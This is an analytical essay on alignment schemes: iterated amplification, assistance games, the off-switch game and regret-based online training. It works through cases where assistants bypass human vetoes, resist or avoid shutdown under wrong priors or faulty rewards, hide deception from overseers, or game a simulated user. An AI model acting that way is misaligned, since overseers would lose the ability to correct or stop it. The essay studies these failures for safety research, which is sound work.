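If every distillation is perfect, the first model answers as the person would alone, the next answers as the person would with help from copies of the first model, and so on. In the limit, the model answers like an endless tree of people who consult people. Christiano calls this tree HCH, a recursive acronym, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018).

The second premise of the asymptotic guarantee is that HCH behaves well. Hubinger hopes it would, because it consists entirely of people and we can control what they do. HCH also has to be capable enough. A reader asked Christiano what a tree of ten levels could solve if each person had one day and could ask the level below ten questions. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed it was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. The reader doubted this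 because one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus.

The first premise is that distillation is exact. Model 0 imitates the unaided person, and each later model *t* imitates the person with copies of model *t* − 1. If each model gives exactly the answers of the person or team it imitates, on every question it will receive, then model *t* answers exactly as a tree of depth *t* would. These questions include all the sub-questions that people in the tree might ask, and questions that never came up in training.

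A model is at a fixed point of the process when it perfectly imitates a person who consults that same model. If the tree is endless, there may be several fixed points. One reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique if the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. Limiting the tree's depth removes this problem.

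### The 2018 experiments and later attempts

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model is given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and must predict where an item ends up after, say, 40 applications. The question splits into where the item is after 20 applications and where the resulting item goes after 20 more. A hard-coded algorithm replaced the person, and a second network learned to imitate this algorithm so that the experimenters did not have to call it each time.

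The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a network trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the hard-coded algorithm, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment showed that the loop can be stable even though the model's training targets change as it learns. Christiano and colleagues note that the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can break down real tasks.

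Most recent work on recursive decomposition leaves out the repeated distillation. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a language model splits a long task and calls itself on the parts. *DAR* (2026) found that such a set-up cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on one set of rule-based problems from 86 per cent to 12.5 per cent, though it made little difference on yes-or-no questions. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and badly formatted output. Training can help. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model gained 12.4 points on average after being trained to delegate. But in the 2018 scheme a person does the delegating, and here the trained system still has to make all the calls.

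Deep Cogito says in the model card for *Cogito v1 preview* that it trained its language models with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the models produce chains of reasoning during training and then learn from them. This repeats distillation, but the amplification comes from the model's own longer reasoning, so good results would not show that a model can learn the judgement of a tree of people.

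### How errors compound

Real distillation is never exact. Suppose the person splits every question in two, needs both sub-answers to be right, and makes no mistakes. Suppose also that each distillation adds an error on 0.1 per cent of questions. Model 0 then has an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Each later model can be wrong because its own distillation failed or because either sub-answer was wrong. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their chances, a rule known as the union bound. If *e*ₜ is the error rate of model *t*, then:

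*e*ₜ ≤ 0.1% + 2*e*ₜ₋₁, which gives *e*ₜ ≤ 0.1% × (2^(*t*+1) − 1)

At *t* = 8, the bound is 51 per cent. The multiplier is 511, the number of people in a tree of that depth, because an error at any of their positions can spoil the final answer. The union bound is a worst case, but if errors at the 511 positions were independent, the chance of at least one would still be 40 per cent. To keep the bound at 1 per cent, the developer would have to reduce the error per round to 1 in 51,100 for *t* = 8, and to about 1 in 210 million for *t* = 20.

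The factor of 2 is the stability ρ of an argument that needs both of its sub-claims. At the other extreme, ρ = 1, the bound would grow by only 0.1 percentage points per round and reach 0.9 per cent at *t* = 8.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, observed errors compounding in real networks, though without a person or sub-questions. They trained small networks on short problems, then repeatedly trained them on their own answers to slightly longer ones. When the digits of each number were in reverse order, networks that had started with sums of up to 16 digits learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. With digits in the usual order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". As training continued, the networks also became less accurate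 on problems for which they had earlier trained on a wrong answer. But they could do well on harder problems if wrong answers were a small enough part of the training data.

### Voting, and why copies fail together

Christiano proposes to counter compounding errors with reliability amplification, which uses redundancy to lower the error rate between rounds. The simplest form is a majority vote. If three independent copies are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. If the person in the calculation above takes a majority of three independent answers to each sub-question, the error rate stays close to 0.1 per cent however many rounds there are.

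Voting can work very well on a suitable task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call to the model chose one move, and the system accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. If copies were independently wrong once in a thousand calls, this rule would accept a wrong move about once in a billion steps. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and each step had one right answer, so votes were easy to compare. Even on this task, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, until the system began to discard overlong and badly formatted responses.

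The copies share the same weights and differ only in the random choices they make while generating text. An error rate of 1 per cent could mean that the model has a 1 per cent chance of answering each question wrongly, or that it has learned wrong answers to 1 per cent of questions and gives them every time. In the second case, a vote among the copies would not correct the errors.

Let *c* be the fraction of errors common to all copies. Voting removes nearly all the other errors, so the factor of 2 in the calculation becomes about 2*c*. The error rate levels off if *c* is below one half, for example at 0.5 per cent when *c* is 0.4, but the bound still grows exponentially if *c* is above one half.

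| Round *t* | No vote | Vote, independent errors | Vote, 90% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 51% | 0.1% | 25% |

Measurements suggest that copies of one model share most of their errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and code. In their statistical model, a copy errs when a hidden score crosses a threshold. Across repeated samples from one model, these scores had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean correlation of 0.84. A majority vote of three samples was barely better than a single sample.

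For models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. In the same statistical model, however many voters there are, the error rate cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*)/√*r*), where *e* is the error rate of one voter, *r* is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *e* at 1 per cent and *r* at 0.6, this minimum is about 0.13 per cent, over four times the error rate of a vote among three independent voters. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a fitted curve to errors rarer than most of those Li and Hai observed.

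Training several models separately and comparing their answers can filter out errors. Lee and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting points, kept only the answers on which at least four agreed, and discarded the other questions. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of the training answers from 31 per cent to 93.3 per cent. But large language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may get worse as models improve. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority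 vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

The person could in principle catch errors that all the copies share. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people who judged questions alone with people who used a model's breakdown into subtasks, many of them already filled in. Overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent without the breakdown and 64.5 per cent with it, but on questions the model got wrong when working alone, accuracy was 36.2 per cent without it and 21.8 per cent with it. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found that this kind of delegation gave the wrong answer on every item about deception. The model's subtasks were about the topic of a conversation, and none involved checking whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. In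 both studies a model chose the subtasks, whereas in Christiano's scheme the person chooses them at first and might delegate the job later.

### Rare and severe errors

An average error rate also does not show how bad the errors are. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one question in a million and otherwise matches its team perfectly. Its error rate is a thousand times lower than the 0.1 per cent in the calculation, but the model would still give about a thousand disastrous answers in a billion uses. A training set of 100,000 questions has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any question that exposes the flaw.

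The average error also depends on which questions are in the training set. Suppose the model always gets one kind of sub-question wrong, and that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 training questions. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average error, but every question that depends on such a sub-question may get a wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues designed their puzzles so that training covered all the sub-questions, and they acknowledge that in realistic settings ensuring this coverage would be the designer's responsibility. A majority vote among copies of the model cannot make up for poor coverage. If each copy is independently wrong 60 per cent of the time on some question, a majority of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

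Because imitation alone leaves these errors unconstrained, Hubinger considers adding a check for catastrophic behaviour. A human overseer, helped by the model, looks for deceptive or dangerous behaviour in the model being trained, either at intervals or as part of the training objective. The check should make no difference if the model predicts perfectly on every possible input, but a real model's safety on unseen questions may depend on it. Hubinger warns that a deceptive model might still hide from a stronger overseer. The overseer also relies on copies of the model and may miss what they miss. Continuing to train on users' questions could help when those questions change, but the correction may come too late if a single error is catastrophic.

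## What do assistance games assume about the assistant?

In debate and iterated amplification, a system learns from people's verdicts or answers, whereas in an assistance game it has to infer a person's goal from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for two players, a human and an assistant:

1. The game draws a starting state of the world and a goal from a probability distribution called the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees the goal.
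2. Both players see the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both get the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and the goal.
4. The world moves to a new state, and the game returns to step 2.

Because the players share a reward, some pair of policies has the highest expected total reward. Proponents hope that the assistant in such a pair asks questions, learns from the human's behaviour and accepts correction, because all of these raise the reward.

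One of their examples shows why these benefits depend on both policies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips. An assistant that expects people to act this way would conclude only that θ is above one half and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the two items are worth 0.04 less, but they signal that θ is close to one half. The assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

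The signal works only if the human sends it and the assistant interprets it correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore distinguish computing an optimal pair of policies from solving the game in practice. The optimal pair is the best the two players could do if they could coordinate perfectly before the human learns the goal. A real person has not coordinated with the assistant in this way.

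Two kinds of error can undermine the guarantee. A model error is a wrong prior, reward function or description of how the human behaves. An optimization error is a failure to find the best policy for the assistant's model. Assuming an ideal learner rules out only optimization errors.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this framework to study whether an assistant would let a person switch it off. The assistant is considering an action but is unsure of its value to the human. It has three options:

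- It can act at once and bypass the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

A rational human allows the action only if its value is positive, so deferring is never worse than the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

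Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring gives 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. If the probability of +10 is 0.99, acting gives 9.8 and deferring gives 9.9.

The advantage of deferring is therefore 4 in the first case and only 0.1 in the second. An assistant that is optimal only to within 0.2 need never defer in the second case. It must defer at least 95 per cent of the time in the first, since each failure to do so loses 4 on average. Near-optimality therefore does least to ensure that the off switch works when the assistant is most confident. If its confidence is justified, the human loses little on average, but the developer can no longer count on being able to stop it.

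### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. If the action has a 0.99 probability of being good, deferring gives 9.4, because the human sometimes blocks a good action. Acting without deferring still gives 9.8, so even an optimal assistant bypasses the human.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a rational human | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
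|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, deferring is better than acting only if the action is more likely to be bad than the human is to make a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and an assistant whose belief about the action's value *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then:

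Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and E[π′(*U*)] is the average slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's choice depends on the action's value. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The assistant has more reason to defer as its uncertainty grows, and less as the human's choices become more random.

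Sometimes the assistant should not defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A designer also can't simply make the assistant as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also caution that the human's decision is the only source of information in their model. If there were another, the assistant might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to act.

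A rational human can also make the wrong choice because they lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each player sees only part of the situation. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), research on this version shows that private information can lead even an aligned assistant to resist shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant in this framework shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows what the human has observed.

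### Training an assistant in Minecraft

Finding an optimal pair of policies is hard even when the model is right. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an exact method that is exponentially faster than earlier ones and does not require the human to be rational. But experiments still used only small sets of possible goals, usually about ten.

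In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human can see the plan for the house. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building further from it.

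For training, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the human with a fixed model that imitates people, so the assistant only had to find the best response to that model instead of reaching an equilibrium with another learning player. They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. They then tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses outside the training set. Each of the middle three rows below adds a change to the row above it.

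| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Blocks the human model placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO | 0.0% | 203 |
| Without the network's memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| Extra training signal for correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO did poorly because the reward was too noisy. The reward depended on the human model's actions as well as the assistant's, and a sensible guess about the plan could still lose a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing, which resembles a local optimum.

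Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduced the noise and made the objective easier to optimize, but it also removed the shared reward on which the safety argument relies. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. One network produces four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block at each position in the plan, and a prediction of the human's next action. A search procedure uses these to simulate possible sequences of moves, and training then adjusts the policy to match the results of the search. After training, the policy worked just as well without the search.

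They also compared this approach with supervised fine-tuning, in which a network first learned to predict the human model's actions and then to imitate an expert human assistant. With a more realistic human model, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9 per cent of the house, while the one trained with AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human assistant, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. Participants were impressed that when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant learned from the correction and broke others like them.

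The results show that a standard training method can fall far short of what is achievable, since AssistanceZero did much better. Nobody knows what an optimal assistant would score, so AssistanceZero's own optimization error is unknown. The game also has no off switch. It tests whether an assistant learns from corrections that help it earn reward, which is easier than accepting a shutdown it considers mistaken.

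### What newer methods can guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. In each round the human sees a goal, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees only the human's action and responds. The comparison class for regret contains every fixed pair of human and assistant policies.

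Over many rounds, their algorithms earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 per cent) of what the best pair would have earned, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee holds only if the human follows a prescribed learning algorithm too.

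A guarantee of 63 per cent of the optimum is too weak to ensure that the assistant obeys the human. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so in the off-switch example a bad action is worth 0, stopping 0.5 and a good action 1. Suppose the human first signals "go" or "stop", and the action is good with probability 0.6. An assistant that obeys the signal earns 0.8 on average, while one that ignores it and always acts earns 0.6. That is 75 per cent of the optimum, so an assistant that always ignores the human would satisfy the guarantee. The algorithms may do better than this in such a small game, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

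*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without training them. Its method lists what the user might want, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. To keep this manageable, it plans only one step ahead. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, so more computation does not by itself make an assistant more likely to consult its user.

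### Optimizing against the wrong model

Assistants can also fail because their model of the human is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same algorithm to train assistants with eight different human models. The two models that simply maximized reward completed 79 and 82 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for human participants. Assistants trained with these two models did worst when tested across all eight human models.

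In such cases, better optimization can make things worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an assistant trained with an overly cooperative simulated user. Whenever the assistant asked whether there was anything to add, the simulated user revealed the next part of its goal. The assistant learned to repeat this vague question, which earned high reward in training but failed on more complex tasks. The researchers then switched to a stricter simulated user.

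A wrong prior can remove the incentive to defer. Suppose an action in the off-switch game is worth 10 if good and -10 if bad, and being switched off is worth 0. The action is good with probability 0.6, but the assistant's prior puts this at 0.99, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The assistant calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. The true values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for deferring. More training on the same model would not help, because acting is already optimal under that model.

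*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection using the example of a programming error. An assistant chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and recommends an option. But in 10 per cent of cases, the assistant's reward function has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. The risky option then looks better than the safe one whichever value is correct, so no recommendation can change the assistant's choice. If the human recommends the safe option, the assistant attributes this to human error.

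The fault and the harmful case coincide 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so the game's expected value is negative whatever the human recommends. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty assistant ignores that too. Carey points out that the earlier theorems do not apply here because they assume the assistant's beliefs about the human's goal are correct, given the evidence.

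If the developer instead hard-codes the assistant to obey shutdown instructions, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty assistant can avoid situations where the human can give the instruction. The developer could give the assistant a large reward for shutting down, but then it would also shut down when it was working properly. A reward that exactly matches what the assistant expects from continuing is fragile, because even the smallest benefit from avoiding the button would lead the assistant to avoid it.

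### How far the replies go

Defenders of assistance games have proposed ways to handle some model errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left wrong models for future work but warned that an overconfident assistant would be difficult to correct. Milli and colleagues later suggested that the assistant follow orders for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. Carey replies that the check can miss serious errors. Suppose the assistant's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The assistant will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then always perform the bad action.

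Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, address priors that put too little weight on the true goal. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of only 20 per cent.

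A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone treats a block placed at the side as the only good move for A and one of two equally good moves for B. If the human makes that move, the probability the robot assigns to A rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot places its own block on top and completes B. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot rules out A and again completes B, so the human cannot get A with either move.

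A robot that expects people to signal their goals would reason differently. Someone who wanted B could show this without losing any reward by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a human who is close to perfectly rational can correct such a robot from any prior that gives both shapes some probability. They extend the result to all games in which the human can signal every goal clearly without losing any reward. They also argue that such a robot responds more to the human even if its model of the human is inaccurate.

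This answers only part of the objection. It can correct a prior that gives the true goal too little weight, but in Carey's example the faulty reward function leaves no goal under which the safe option is best. Carey still thinks it feasible to describe an assistance game that includes a small, verified shutdown module which the assistant has no incentive to remove. The off switch would then depend on that module being correct and on the assistant's incentive to keep it, instead of on the whole prior and reward function.

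In practice, an optimization error can also cause a model error. In AssistanceZero, gradient descent trains the network that predicts the human's plan, so imperfect training can give the assistant wrong beliefs. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the network's predictions tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and they added a penalty to counteract this. Without the penalty, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25 to 18 per cent in a small test, though the margins of error overlap. If a similar fault led an assistant to put the probability of a good outcome at 0.99 when the evidence supported only 0.6, the error would affect its decision to defer in the same way as a wrong prior. An assistant of this kind therefore has to be an ideal learner in its predictions as well as its actions.

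## What do regret-based schemes assume about continued training?

The schemes described so far need a system that already behaves well when people begin to rely on it. A regret-based scheme lets the system make mistakes while in use and relies on online training, which is continued training on the cases it encounters. If each mistake does little harm and training corrects mistakes quickly, the total damage stays small. The ideal learner here has low regret, meaning its accumulated losses stay close to those of the best alternative in the comparison class.

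### The low-stakes argument

In 2021 Christiano argued that online training could reduce a large part of alignment to finding a good objective. His argument covers low-stakes situations, where no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A situation is low-stakes only if AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize resources faster than developers can correct them.

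The argument first splits the total loss into the losses from single decisions. The loss from a decision is the value given up if the system behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Suppose aligned behaviour throughout is worth 100. If the first decision loses 1, aligned behaviour can still achieve at most 99. If the second loses nothing and the third loses 2, the final outcome is worth 97. The shortfall of 3 is the sum of the three losses. If a system trains on an exact measure of these losses, its regret relative to an aligned system therefore equals the total shortfall.

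The argument then uses a standard result from online learning, that regret grows no faster than √*T* over *T* decisions. If one decision can cause a loss of at most *s*, and retraining is delayed by *k* decisions, the total loss is at most of order *s* × *k* × √*T*. The table omits constants and sets *s* = 1.

| Decisions *T* | Total loss allowed, *k* = 100 | Average loss, *k* = 100 | Average loss, *k* = 10 |
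|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With *k* = 100, a system could make each of its first 10,000 decisions as badly as possible and still satisfy the bound. Retraining ten times as often makes the bound ten times tighter.

The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. In a discussion of online training for iterated amplification, a reader pointed out that a system that had made few mistakes so far might still be able to get its next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding the bound. Those mistakes could come after deployment, when human feedback might be too slow to correct a fast system. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but he wanted a guarantee only about average performance over the whole sequence.

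Low stakes also do not make a bad objective safe. Christiano describes a world where any big change takes thousands of small steps, yet AI systems still do great harm because people cannot understand the steps. He concedes that nobody can compute exactly how good or bad a decision was, since that may depend on facts that emerge years later.

### Where the proof needs convexity

The √*T* result holds for convex losses. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve, so every local optimum is also a global one. The proof for a single weight shows where this matters. Let *w*ₜ be the weight at step *t*, *g*ₜ the gradient there, η the step size and *u* any fixed weight to compare with. One step of gradient descent changes the squared distance to *u* as follows:

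(*w*ₜ₊₁ − *u*)² = (*w*ₜ − *u*)² − 2η*g*ₜ(*w*ₜ − *u*) + η²*g*ₜ²

If we add this up over *T* steps, all the squared distances cancel except the first and the last. Let *D* be the starting distance from *u* and *G* the largest gradient. Then:

sum of *g*ₜ(*w*ₜ − *u*) ≤ *D*²/(2η) + η*G*²*T*/2

With a step size of *D*/(*G*√*T*), the right-hand side is *DG*√*T*. The proof so far requires only bounded gradients, but the last step requires convexity. If the loss is convex, the loss at *w*ₜ exceeds the loss at *u* by at most *g*ₜ(*w*ₜ − *u*), so the regret is also at most *DG*√*T*.

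Neural networks do not have convex losses. On the toy curve from the first section, the gradient is zero at the local optimum *w* = 0, so *g*ₜ(*w*ₜ − *u*) is zero for a learner stuck there. But its loss is 27 higher than at the global optimum, *u* = 3, so its regret is 27*T*, which grows much faster than √*T*.

### Comparing with the best learnable model

Christiano acknowledges that the proof does not cover neural networks. He replies that when gradient descent misses the optimum, aligned and unaligned models both perform worse, so the right comparison is with the best model that training can find. He considers a regret bound against that model plausible, though his argument is heuristic. He adds that any satisfactory alignment scheme already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

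This works if poor optimization lowers the scores of both kinds of model by about the same amount. Suppose instead that an ideal aligned model would score 1.00 per decision, but training can find only a clumsy version that scores 0.90. Training can also find a model with a slightly different goal that scores 0.95. The misaligned model is then the best learnable one, and a learner could have zero regret by copying it, yet fall short of the ideal aligned model by 0.05 per decision forever. With *s* = 1 and *k* = 100, this shortfall exceeds Christiano's bound after 4 million decisions.

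An aligned policy can also be hard to learn because it earns little more reward in training than a misaligned one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns reward for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. The mouse shows goal misgeneralization if it still navigates well in new mazes but heads for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

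The first theorem concerns training that only comes close to the highest average reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in 1 per cent of training mazes. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so a guarantee that training gets within 0.01 of the optimum cannot rule it out. If the goals conflict in 90 per cent of mazes after deployment, and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each of those mazes, it loses more than 0.72 on average.

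This happened in the experiments. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, agents went to the corner unless about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, having it elsewhere in 1 per cent of cases was enough. Agents trained only on mazes with the cheese away from the corner did learn to find it, so the network was capable of learning the right policy. Whether a policy is "learnable" therefore depends on the training cases as well as the network.

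Online training can help with this problem. If mazes with the cheese elsewhere become common in deployment, training on them gives the system an incentive to look for the cheese. It keeps making mistakes until the retraining takes effect, but these are acceptable when the stakes are low. Christiano's reply is reasonable when the aligned policy can be learned from cases the system will eventually encounter. It fails if training cannot find that policy however many cases the system sees, and no general theorem rules this out.

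### Can a network keep learning?

Christiano wrote that he would revise his view if experiments showed problems with online bounds, and that the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with the theory. More recent work on loss of plasticity, in which long training makes a network worse at learning from new data, gives some reason for caution.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual words. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per language, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it improved. Training on the other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese at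 first, but every model eventually became slower to learn it.

The amount of training before the decline began grew as roughly the 0.83 power of model size, so doubling the size multiplied it by about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the fitted curve puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens. The effect was small enough that differences between languages could hide it, but it also appeared in three smaller models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

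How quickly the data change also affects whether a network can keep learning. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits with random labels, which they reassigned for each new task. Its accuracy on the training pictures fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in small steps, the network largely kept its ability to learn.

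Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a minimum that moves slowly enough. Their proof assumes that the loss is convex near the minimum, and it does not show that the minimum is good. A learner at *w* = 0 on the toy curve could follow that minimum as the curve shifted, while its loss stayed 27 above the best available.

The danger for a regret-based scheme is that an older network takes longer to adapt to each change, so total loss grows faster than √*T*. A developer may be able to prevent this, for example by resetting inactive parts of the network or limiting the growth of its weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest both methods but did not test them. The experiments show that a developer cannot assume a network will adapt as well after years of training as it did at the start. They do not refute Christiano's conjecture, because they measured the speed of learning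 rather than regret against an aligned model.

### Gradient equilibrium

Gradient descent does have a guarantee that needs no convexity, but it is about gradients instead of losses. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, say that a learner reaches gradient equilibrium if the average of all the gradients it has met tends to zero. With a constant step size η, the proof takes one line. Each step moves the weight by −η times the gradient, so after *T* steps:

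average gradient = (first weight − latest weight) / (η*T*)

The right-hand side tends to zero if the weights stay bounded, or at least grow more slowly than *T*. For a single weight, this happens if the gradients are bounded and always push the weight back toward zero once it is far enough away.

Neither gradient equilibrium nor low regret implies the other. Suppose the loss is |*w*|, the distance of the weight from zero. A learner that alternates between *w* = 1 and *w* = −1 is in gradient equilibrium because its gradients, +1 and −1, average to zero, but its regret is high because its loss is 1 every round. A learner whose weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has low regret because its average loss tends to zero, but it is not in gradient equilibrium because its gradient is always +1.

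The property is still useful for some purposes. Suppose a monitor gives each output of an AI system a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the developer wants a person to review the most suspicious 5 per cent. Gradient descent can adjust the review threshold after every output. If the threshold starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the bound in Angelopoulos and colleagues keeps the share of outputs reviewed within 11/*T* of the target after *T* outputs. The gap is therefore at most one percentage point after 1,100 outputs, even if an adversary chooses the scores.

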